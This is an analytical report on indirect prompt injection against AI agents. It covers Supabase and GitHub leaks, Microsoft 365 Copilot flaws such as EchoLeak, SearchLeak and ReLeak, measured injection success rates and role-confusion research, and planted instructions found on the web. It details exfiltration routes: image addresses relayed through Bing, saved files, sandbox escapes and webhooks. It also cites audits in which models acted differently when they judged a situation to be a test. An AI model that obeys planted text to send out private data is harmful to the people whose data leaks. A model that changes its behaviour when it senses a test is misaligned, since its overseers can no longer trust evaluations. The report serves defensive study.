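Supabase's databases can restrict which rows each user may read. These restrictions worked for ordinary users, but they could not protect the tokens from the agent in this scenario, which used an account exempt from them. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the connector does not bypass row restrictions, but agreed that this agent had used a more privileged account.

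Supabase had already tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. It also tested these warnings on weaker models and experimented with a separate model to detect dangerous content. It reported that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and that it knew of no customer who had lost data through the connector. Its main advice was to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies instead of live customer data. That suits developers building an application, but it doesn't help a support agent that has to answer real customers.

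Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which closes this route because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. The agent can still read both the planted text and the tokens, so it could send the tokens out with another tool, such as a web fetch. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode. It now recommends read-only access to a single project by default, but a developer who leaves out the project setting gives the server access to every project in the account.

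In June 2025, Willison raised a similar concern about replies to support tickets through Atlassian's MCP server. It was unclear at the time whether Atlassian had fixed the problem.

### Why a check at the tool call can miss the leak

Many checks run when an agent proposes a tool call. They can compare the address of a web fetch with an allowlist because the call includes the data's destination. When a call adds a row to a database or saves a file, the only destination it includes is one of the company's own systems, so a check for traffic leaving the network detects none.

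In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the harness could have refused the write if it had known who could read it. The repository was already public, and the customer could open the ticket. That information was in GitHub's settings and in the design of the support system, but the tool call did not include it. A better check would look up who can read the destination before each write and compare them with the people allowed to read the private data the agent had collected. This is more work than checking a tool's name, though for a public repository it could take only one extra query.

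Some leaks would get past even that check, because the audience grows later. Suppose that on Monday, planted text makes the company assistant add salary figures to a summary and save it in a folder that only the personnel team can open. On Thursday, a member of the team shares the folder with an outside consultant. If t₁ is the time of the write and t₂ a later time, then

R(a, t₁) ⊆ P(d), but R(a, t₂) ⊄ P(d)

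where R(a, t) is the set of people who can read destination a at time t. The check on Monday gave the right answer, and on Thursday the agent did nothing that the harness could check. The file store could still catch the leak if it examined the folder's contents before letting anyone share it. It would have to recognise the salary figures inside a summary that, as far as its own records show, an authorised employee's assistant wrote.

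This delay gives the attack more chances to fail or be discovered. A direct request delivers the data within seconds, while the consultant in the example may never receive access to the folder or pass the file on. A copy in a ticket or a public repository also stays where staff can find it, sometimes before the attacker does. A deferred channel is more useful to an attacker who can open the destination at any time, as in the GitHub and Supabase cases, than to one who must wait for an employee to share something.

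Webhooks would be especially hard to check because they can send data automatically. Suppose the company's ticket system uses a webhook to send a copy of every updated ticket to an outside analytics service. If planted text makes the assistant add private notes to a ticket, the harness approves an edit to an internal record, and the ticket system then sends the notes out under its own permissions. If the webhook included only the ticket's number and status, the notes would stay inside the company.

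This scenario follows from how webhooks work, but no case described here depended on a webhook that fired after the agent wrote something, and clear reports of one elsewhere are hard to find. Attackers and researchers may have had little reason to try it, since images and web requests are simpler. Such leaks may also attract less notice, because the transfer appears only in the records of the system that sent it, among the similar messages that system sends all day. A company can still check its own exposure by listing the webhooks on every system its agent can write to, along with what each one sends and who receives it.

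## What happened as Microsoft 365 Copilot gained new abilities?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It searches the emails, chats and files that its user is allowed to read, so it resembles the company assistant working under the account manager's login. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published several ways to steal data through it. Copilot now also saves documents and runs programs, and a related Microsoft agent sends messages. Some of these functions became ways to send private data out, and one older route opened again after Microsoft had fixed an attack that used it.

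The table lists the main flaws Microsoft has fixed, in the order it fixed them. The CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, and severity is scored from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | How the attacker's text got in | What sent the data out | Fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | An email that Copilot retrieved | A Microsoft Teams service, after the browser requested an image | May 2025 | 9.3 |
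| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | A link that the user clicked | Bing, after the browser requested an image | By 15 June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501) | An email that Copilot retrieved | A program that Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |
| ReLeak, saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | An email that Copilot retrieved | Microsoft's software for processing stored files | 11 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
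| ReLeak, image (CVE-2026-124115) | An email that Copilot retrieved | Bing, after the browser requested an image | 15 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June and called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported.

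The attacker emailed planted instructions to an employee, who did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search could return the email along with private documents, putting both in the model's context. If the model followed the instructions, it put private data into the address of an image in its answer. That data could be anything in Copilot's context. To load the image, the employee's browser sent a request with that address to a Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to an outside server.

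The attacker had to guess what the employee would ask, because the email had to rank among the top results for that question. BeyondMachines notes that attackers could improve their odds by sending several emails on subjects staff often ask about, such as onboarding or HR rules. Even then, the attack would have failed against any employee whose questions never brought up one of the emails.

The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how a single email got past several of Microsoft's existing defences against this kind of attack in turn, including a classifier to detect planted instructions and a content security policy that allowed the Teams service. CyberInsider's *EchoLeak exploit enables silent data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack also relied on unusual Markdown, the notation that chat applications turn into headings, links and images. The attacker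 could prepare the email both to get past the classifier on the way in and to affect what the application did with the answer on the way out.

The May 2025 fix ended the leak Aim Labs had demonstrated, but it didn't make the model reliably ignore instructions in email. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) reported that after Microsoft changed its defences, Copilot could still treat instructions from untrusted sources as part of its task.

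### Copilot Cowork and SearchLeak

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, could send messages to its user's inbox without approval, and opening one could leak data. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed this. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* also reports a weakness in the sandbox where Cowork runs programs.

Approval rules often distinguish between messages to other people and messages to oneself. This distinction is less safe when the program that displays the message can contact outside sites, because sending something to the wrong person is then not the only danger.

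Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked the link, the search page opened with the attacker's instructions in place of a question, and Copilot followed them immediately. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of an image.

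SearchLeak's text arrived where the employee's own request normally goes, so a defence that inspects only retrieved documents would have missed it. EchoLeak's text arrived as a search result, which software could in principle have labelled as outside content. The SearchLeak attacker also didn't have to guess what the employee would ask or wait for a search to retrieve a planted document. Somebody did have to click a link, although a link to microsoft.com is unlikely to make people suspicious or trigger mail filters.

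The remedies differ too. A search page can put the text from a link in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, so they can read it first. That would not stop instructions planted in an email that Copilot retrieves while answering the user's own question.

The same Varonis researcher, Dolev Taler, had already used this entry point in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Enterprise search still accepted instructions from a link, even though Microsoft was supposed to guard the enterprise version more heavily.

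The attack relied on two more weaknesses to get the data out. Microsoft's software turned any image code in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The page's content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch outside pictures on request. The browser therefore sent the data to Bing, which passed it on to the attacker's site. As with the allowlists for Superhuman and Claude Cowork, an outsider could receive data sent to a destination the company had approved.

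Varonis chose an email subject line that contained a security code. The Next Web points out that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, so an attacker could use one to get into another account. Copilot could also search the employee's calendar and the files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services.

### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but the flaw scored lower on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported CVSS scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference to the click the attack required, which Microsoft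 counted as user interaction and the database did not.

An attacker could use SearchLeak over the internet, without an account and without much difficulty. For a flaw like this that exposes data but doesn't alter or destroy it, the CVSS formula reduces to

score = 3.595 + 4.573 × u, rounded up to one decimal place

The first number reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, and the second reflects how easy the attack is, leaving aside any user action. The value of u is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not. The score is 6.43, rounded up to 6.5, if the click counts as user action, and 7.48, rounded up to 7.5, if it doesn't.

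The published records differ on who chose which score. A comparison by the database, NVD, shows agreement on seven of the eight settings, which fits a dispute only over whether the attack needs a user's click. But Enginsight's *CVE-2026-42824* lists 6.5 as the score from NIST, the agency that runs the database. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), an unofficial copy of Microsoft's entry, shows 7.5 with no user interaction. The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's entry and the database. Microsoft or the database may have revised its score during June.

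The attack that Varonis demonstrated works only if someone clicks, so the 6.5 score follows the standard more closely. Neither score measures how much a company could have lost, because the formula can give the same value for confidentiality whether an attacker takes one security code or a whole mailbox.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a security company, bought Aim Labs' parent company in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published ReLeak, a set of three further attacks on Copilot. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that all three begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. The attacks differ in how they send the data out.

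One chain used an image in Copilot's answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request, with the private data in its address, to the attacker's server. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. ReLeak combined EchoLeak's way of getting instructions in with a way of getting data out much like SearchLeak's, so the attack again required no clicks.

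Another chain used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and followed the link, so the user did not have to open it. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, the requests reached Cato's server between one and eight minutes after the chat ended.

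This is one of the clearest public examples of a deferred channel, and a check that worked in the GitHub case would miss it. Suppose the company assistant saves a summary in the account manager's own folder. The harness could check who can open the folder and correctly find only the account manager, who is entitled to read everything in the summary. The summary would still leak, because the file store contacts an outside server while processing the document. To prevent this, someone has to control what the file store may contact, or remove outside links before the assistant saves anything.

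The remaining chain used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python programs in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato found a way around this isolation, and a program sent private data directly to an outside server. A program can send much more data than fits in an image address, so an attacker could probably have sent out whole documents this way. In August 2026, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, had also reported a sandbox escape in Copilot that began with a malicious document.

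Antipov reports that the code interpreter flaw first scored 7.4 and later 8.6. Public accounts don't explain the revision. One possibility is that the scorer stopped counting user interaction, which would produce exactly this increase under the CVSS formula if the flaw also crosses a security boundary. That would repeat the SearchLeak dispute, but it would be harder to settle because the user in a zero-click attack still has to ask Copilot something. Other changes to the CVSS settings could produce the same scores.

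Cato's researchers found these flaws by directing other AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed the attempts that Copilot refused and adjusted the next ones. Attackers could use the same method, and Microsoft could use it to test new functions before release.

### What the fixes closed

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Antipov and Pixel Magazine agree on the three dates of the fixes, and Faisal matches each date to a flaw. The code interpreter fix therefore took at most 50 days from Cato's report, and the image fix took at least 87. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Two of the three CVE entries were still empty when Cato published.

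The long wait for the image repair is surprising, because Microsoft had dealt with SearchLeak's use of Bing only weeks before Cato's first report. Varonis' account suggests one explanation. SearchLeak worked only if the link could give Copilot instructions (L), the browser requested the image before the clean-up (B), and Bing fetched the outside address (F):

leak = L ∧ B ∧ F

Microsoft could stop SearchLeak by removing any one of its three parts. But if it changed only how Copilot handled links, for instance, Bing could still have passed on data in an attack that arrived by email. It isn't clear from the published accounts which parts Microsoft changed in June. Varonis advised security teams to review every approved site that fetches addresses supplied by users, which would have included Bing however the attack got in.

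According to Pixel Magazine, the ReLeak fixes also closed the three paths by which data left. None of the accounts mentions a change that makes Copilot disregard instructions in an email. Cato attributed the underlying weakness to Copilot's inability to reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and found that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three attack chains. In Faisal's report, the team complains that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

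That criticism is fair as far as the model is concerned, but closing routes is still a reasonable choice. Microsoft can test whether a sandbox still lets traffic out, while it has no comparable way to establish that a model will never follow instructions planted in an email. A closed route also protects against every planted text that would have used it, including wording nobody has thought of yet. But Microsoft has to find the routes first, and each function that can store or send something may add one.

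Microsoft told customers that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak, BeyondMachines reported, and The Next Web reported the same about SearchLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks involving ReLeak when it published. Microsoft's lack of evidence is somewhat reassuring because it runs the service and can examine server records that customers never see. But requests that pass through Bing or a file-processing service could be hard to distinguish from normal traffic, so Microsoft might not recognise a theft in its own logs.

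### How much one product's record can show

File creation and code execution each gave data a new way out of Copilot, as Faisal says. Faisal also counts image display as a new route, but EchoLeak had already used it in 2025. Microsoft had trouble securing this older function, and three of the five flaws in the table sent data out through an image.

The reports also give no success rates. Each describes an attack that worked, and the accounts of ReLeak do not give the number of failed attempts. Copilot clearly refused some, since Cato's agents learned from its refusals, but the reports do not show whether Microsoft's filters stopped a large majority of attempts or only a few.

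A busier year for discoveries also does not mean that Copilot became less safe, because Cato's automated testing could have found flaws in 2026 that a manual search would have missed in 2025. EchoLeak and SearchLeak came out a year apart, and Reprompt affected a different version of Copilot, although The Next Web counted the three as disclosures within six months, each defeating protections from the previous fix. Other flaws received much less attention. For example, INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed a Copilot flaw that could disclose information in *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), with a severity of 7.5.

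Cato and Varonis both sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to study a widely used assistant and to describe their findings in dramatic terms. Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real, but they can't establish that Copilot is more exposed than its competitors, because a competitor with fewer published flaws may have had fewer people looking for them.

Microsoft customers can build agents with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, which offer the same code interpreter. Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed whether the ReLeak flaws also affected those agents.

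## How often do models follow planted instructions, and why?

The reports on Copilot gave no success rates, but other researchers have run controlled tests in which they plant instructions many times and count how often the agent follows them. The rates ranged from zero to more than 70%, depending on the model, the attack and the task.

### One stream of tokens

The cause is the shared channel that NIST described. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Ordinary software can keep the two apart. For example, a program can send a database a fixed query and, separately, the text a customer typed into a form, so the database never runs the customer's text as a command. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write a language model's input as

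z = concat(I_T, O_U)

where I_T is the trusted instructions, O_U is the untrusted content, and concat means joining them end to end. For the company assistant, I_T contains the company's standing instructions and the account manager's question, while O_U contains the tickets, emails and web pages. The model computes each new token from all of z.

The harness puts role tags around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the company, the user, the model itself or a tool. Developers train their models to give these roles different authority, so that a model can use a tool's output in its answer without following instructions in it. An outsider normally can't forge the tags, because the harness adds them. But the tags are also tokens, and as Alpay and Alpay point out, adding them does not stop untrusted text from influencing the next token. Whether a model treats the text inside a tool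 tag as data or as instructions depends on what it learned in training.

### How models judge whose text they are reading

A model might resist a planted command because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, which would protect it however the attacker worded the command. Or it might recognise the command as similar to attacks in its training data, which would protect it only against familiar attacks. The model ignores the command in both cases, so you can't tell the reason from its behaviour. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the models' internals instead.

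They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it processes a token and estimate which role the model has assigned to that token. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also tends to sound like a user, so a probe trained on them could pick up either signal. The researchers therefore took passages of web text and wrapped identical copies in the tags for five roles: system, user, private reasoning, reply and tool. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn only their effect. For a token t with internal state h_t, its score for the user role is

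Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

The researchers then tried a probe on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's private reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role. It still scored 83% after they removed every tag, and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's. The model had apparently identified the reasoning by its style.

To test a case more like a planted ticket, Ye and colleagues put users' text from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. The text's user score averaged between 76% and 88% in the four models they tested, though it should have been near zero if the models relied on tags. The tool score never passed 20%. They call this role confusion, because the model gives text the authority of whichever role it sounds like.

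The later the company's own instructions appeared in the input, the less the model represented them as the company's, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. A warning at the end of a long set of standing instructions may therefore influence the model less than the company expects.

To connect role confusion to theft, the researchers gave an agent a private file and asked it to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same command to send the file out, presented in one of 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the theft succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The probe's scores could be used to predict this before the model wrote its first token.

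These results show that the score predicts success, but they are weaker evidence that role confusion causes it. The 212 presentations may have differed in other ways that affect obedience, although the score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for one obvious difference. A separate experiment, which combined harmful requests typed by a user with text imitating a trusted role, supports a causal link more directly. When the researchers rewrote the text to remove the imitation but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

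Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist planted instructions mainly because they have memorized known attacks. This would explain why, in earlier work they cite, human testers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. It would also mean that better training has a drawback, since a model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious may not readily carry out the account manager's genuine requests.

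The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models may keep roles apart better. Outsiders usually can't check, because a probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give for their best models.

### A test with a knowledge base and a web tool

Rall and colleagues tested a situation close to the company assistant's. The user asked the agent only to summarize a web page, but the page contained planted text with instructions to send out a budget figure from the agent's knowledge base. The researchers wrote the planted text from 89 templates, each in 12 versions, for 1,068 attempts per model. They tested 28 models, for almost 30,000 attempts in all.

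Grok 4, from xAI, sent the secret in 72.4% of attempts. Mercury, from Inception, followed with 29.1%, and the largest Qwen3 model with 28.3%. Six models never sent it, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The average over all 28 models was 7.5%, but it is little help to a company choosing one, because 15 of them were below 2% and Grok 4 alone accounted for about a third of the successful thefts.

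Rall and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its success rate. Four families in the test included a smaller and a larger model:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.2% (33 billion parameters) | 28.3% (235 billion) |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% (109 billion) | 10.1% (402 billion) |
| Hermes 4 | 6.0% (70 billion) | 0.1% (406 billion) |
| gpt-oss | 1.0% (21 billion) | 0.0% (117 billion) |

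In three of the four model families, the larger model sent the secret less often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen3 model sent it more than three times as often. Comparisons between families are even less predictable. A Gemini model with 8 billion parameters sent the secret at a rate of 0.3%, far below the rate for the larger Llama 4 model.

The researchers think safety training matters more than model size. They credit the low rates of OpenAI's models to training on examples with conflicting instructions, including conflicts that come from tools. This is plausible, but they did not compare versions of one model with and without such training. They also found that models from the same maker generally behaved alike, though the rates for xAI's three models ranged from 4.5% to 72.4%.

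A model can score zero without resisting the planted text. To steal the budget figure, the agent had to look it up, put it into a web request and send the request. The experiment counted only secrets that arrived, so a weak model that obeyed the text but failed at one of these steps would also have scored zero. A more capable successor might obey just as readily and succeed.

A determined attacker might achieve higher rates than the experiment found. Each rate averages over all the templates, while an attacker can choose the ones that work. In their original form, some templates succeeded against up to 30% of the models, even though people had known about several of them since 2023. The researchers also tried each version only once per model. Models can respond differently to the same text, so repeated attempts would probably have produced more thefts.

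Other features of the test made the attack easier. The agent went straight to the attacker's page, and the system had no filter or approval step. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, so even the ranking of companies may have changed.

### The same model can resist one request and obey another

Two earlier benchmarks also test agents with planted text. Alpay and Alpay describe AgentDojo as an environment for trying out attacks and defences on agents that use tools, and InjecAgent as a complementary set of tests for indirect prompt injection. Alpay and Alpay built AgentSecBench as a smaller, more tightly controlled test. Each attack has a harmless twin with the same request but no planted instruction, and the measure is

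advantage = (violations under attack ÷ attacks) − (violations in twins ÷ twins)

A violation is an output that contains a forbidden marker or names a forbidden action. The subtraction is meant to remove violations the model would have produced anyway, but there were none. The experiment had 576 runs, covering two Qwen3 models and six arrangements of defences.

Without any defence, how often the two models followed planted instructions varied widely across the three kinds of task. When planted text in a document asked them to add a marker to a summary, they did so in none of 16 attempts. When another customer's record contained a secret and the planted text asked for it, they revealed it in three of 16. When a tool's output asked for a forbidden action, they proposed the action in 15 of 16. Testing only on summaries would therefore have made the models look safe.

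These models were very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the exact rates about the models companies use for agents. The scoring also misses secrets that the model paraphrases. Putting labels around the untrusted text did not help overall, which fits the account of role confusion. Attacks succeeded 21 times out of 48 with labels and 18 times without them, a difference too small to show that labels do harm.

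### Newer models

Companies that develop models now publish some injection rates, often in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's August 2026 update for its GPT-5.6 models used an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker plays the user. Sol's average failure rate was 3.77% in the tests of indirect attacks, which put instructions in emails, web pages, files and other material, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other two models in the family.

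Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate, though some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of tests. A company with a retrieval agent should look at the indirect rate, because a low rate for direct attacks is little evidence that the agent will resist instructions planted in tickets.

Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported even larger differences between settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

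OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced both models, and the newer ones seem to resist planted instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports an improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, based partly on a new benchmark. A company can't calculate its risk from these comparisons without also knowing how often a model follows planted instructions in a setting like its own.

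Developers' tests are also less reliable if models behave differently when they detect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The audit covered general behaviour, not planted instructions, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes what the model does. If it makes models more careful, artificial tests could underestimate how often they follow planted instructions.

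### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

A small chance of success adds up if an agent reads planted text many times. Let p be the chance that one reading leads to a theft and n the number of readings. If the readings are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this comes to about 63%. The table gives other combinations. It includes a p of 3.77% because that was GPT-5.6 Sol's average for indirect attacks.

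| Chance per reading | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A reading here means one instance of planted text entering the model's context, and most questions never cause one. If the company's staff give the assistant 50,000 tasks a year and 2% of them retrieve planted text, there are 1,000 readings a year. Most companies probably see far fewer, but an attacker can easily raise the number by filing more tickets.

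The formula also shows that a model with a perfect test result may still fail in repeated use. Suppose a model resists all 1,068 attacks in a test like the one by Rall and colleagues. If the attempts were independent, the largest p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰⁶⁸ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.28%. At that rate, the probability of at least one theft in 1,000 readings is about 94%. The test result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

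In practice, readings are often not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to reach a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make it almost certain. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some of the attacks probably worked quickly while others almost never did, so repeating those added little.

If one of ten planted texts always works and the other nine never do, the average p is 10%, and the formula gives 65% for ten readings. But if the assistant reads one randomly chosen text ten times, the true chance of theft is only 10%. If it reads each of the ten texts once, theft is certain. The formula can therefore be too high when the assistant keeps reading the same text, and too low when an attacker plants a variety of texts.

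Attackers can also learn from refusals. Cato's AI agents used Copilot's to adjust their next attempts, so p rose as they went on. A model update can raise or lower p for every customer overnight. And if staff notice a suspicious ticket after the first few readings and delete it, the remaining readings never happen. The 63% is best treated as a warning that rare failures matter at scale, not as a forecast for any company.

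### How much of the corpus would leave

None of the research tests described here measures how much of a corpus an attacker could take. The agent in the experiment by Rall and colleagues had only one secret to leak, and the agent in the theft test by Ye and colleagues had only one file. In AgentSecBench, the other customer's record was already in the model's context, so the model didn't have to search for it.

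If m is the average number of documents that leave in a successful attack, the expected loss per reading is

expected loss = p × m

Suppose one agent obeys planted instructions in 4% of readings and sends one document each time, while another obeys in 0.4% but sends 200. Over 1,000 readings, the first would lose about 40 documents and the second about 800, so ranking them by success rate would wrongly rate the second as safer. Tests currently estimate the success rate, p, but the number of documents sent per success, m, depends heavily on factors they leave out, such as how many searches the harness allows and how much each outbound channel can carry.

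Tran and colleagues describe a method for attackers who ask the questions themselves. An attacking program uses passages that have already leaked to write its next questions, alternating between exploring new subjects and following up what it has found, to cover more and more of the hidden collection. Planted text could in principle make a retrieval agent do something similar inside the company, but the agent would have to keep following the planted instructions through dozens of tool calls, despite the competing influence of the user's request and each new batch of passages. Leaking a single budget figure takes only a few calls, so a high rate in that test doesn't show that an agent would persist long enough to leak an entire file store.

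Measuring how many documents an attack takes would require a test corpus with thousands of documents, realistic limits on the agent's searches, and a record of everything that reaches the attacker's server. Researchers could then report that number alongside the success rate. They would also need to consider which documents were taken, because even a small leak can be serious. The security code in the SearchLeak demonstration fitted into one subject line.

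## Has this been seen outside research?

There seems to be no public record of a confirmed theft of an organisation's document collection through planted text. People have put instructions for AI agents on thousands of live web pages, and a few have aimed them at agents doing real work. But in the public cases where planted text extracted private documents, security researchers ran the attacks.

### Four grades of evidence

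Reports of attacks "in the wild" can rest on very different evidence, which falls roughly into four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher's attack works on a real product | Whether anyone else uses it |
| Planted text | Instructions for agents are on a live site | Whether an agent with private data has read them |
| Attempt | The text has reached an agent at work | Whether the agent obeyed |
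| Confirmed theft | Private documents reached an outsider because of planted text | How many other thefts nobody noticed |

EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and the GitHub case are all demonstrations, but lists of incidents don't always make this clear. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) includes the GitHub case and a 2024 Slack AI case among its incidents, although researchers staged both. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also covers the GitHub attack, but makes clear that its six public cases are demonstrations against real systems.

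### Planted text on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched the public web for planted instructions. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in such instructions. Most matches were harmless, often articles explaining the attack. Google therefore used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place on its page, and people then reviewed the results.

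Much of what remained was fairly innocent. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as asking an assistant to change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context, tried to get their business recommended, or told agents to stay away. Several sites had commands telling assistants to delete files on the user's computer. A "small number" of the instructions aimed to steal data, but Google gave no count. Its example came from a site author who was experimenting. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

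Google reported no successful attack, but its method could not have found one, because an archived page contains the instructions but no record of what an agent did after reading them. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without a count, since a rise from 25 cases to 33 would give the same percentage.

The security company Forcepoint also published findings that April. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten cases the company found by monitoring live sites for four stock phrases. Two were meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 payment and the other through donations. Others were meant to delete files, send visitors to a particular site, promote the site's author or make an assistant refuse to answer. Only one included a request for private data, an API key, which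 works like a password for programs. The same text mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of one.

Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but does not document any agent obeying the planted instructions. Freestone (2026) later made a stronger claim in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, citing Google and Forcepoint as showing that attackers were using these attacks to steal data from production systems. Neither company's report shows that. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data security products.

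Sewani also takes the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but a much larger study suggests that people may be copying familiar wording onto their own sites without an organised group, often to disrupt or identify AI crawlers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other indexes of the internet. They confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions, of which 54 templates accounted for 95%. Among the 1.2 billion addresses, about one page in 124,000 had planted text, and the site's own operator had put it there in 81% of cases.

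Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing planted text. Smaller models followed the planted text up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These tests measured whether planted text could disrupt a summary, which is much easier than making a model search a corpus and send out its contents.

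All these searches looked for known phrases on public pages. An attacker who wants one company's documents can avoid those phrases and can plant instructions in an email, a ticket or a sales form, none of which outsiders can scan. The counts are therefore good evidence about site owners and pranksters, but not about attackers with a particular target.

### Criminal interest

Some planted text does come from criminals. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, described a scam advert with hidden instructions meant to make AI ad checkers approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a checker in use. It rated attacks by what the attacker was trying to make the AI do, because defenders had little information about which methods succeeded.

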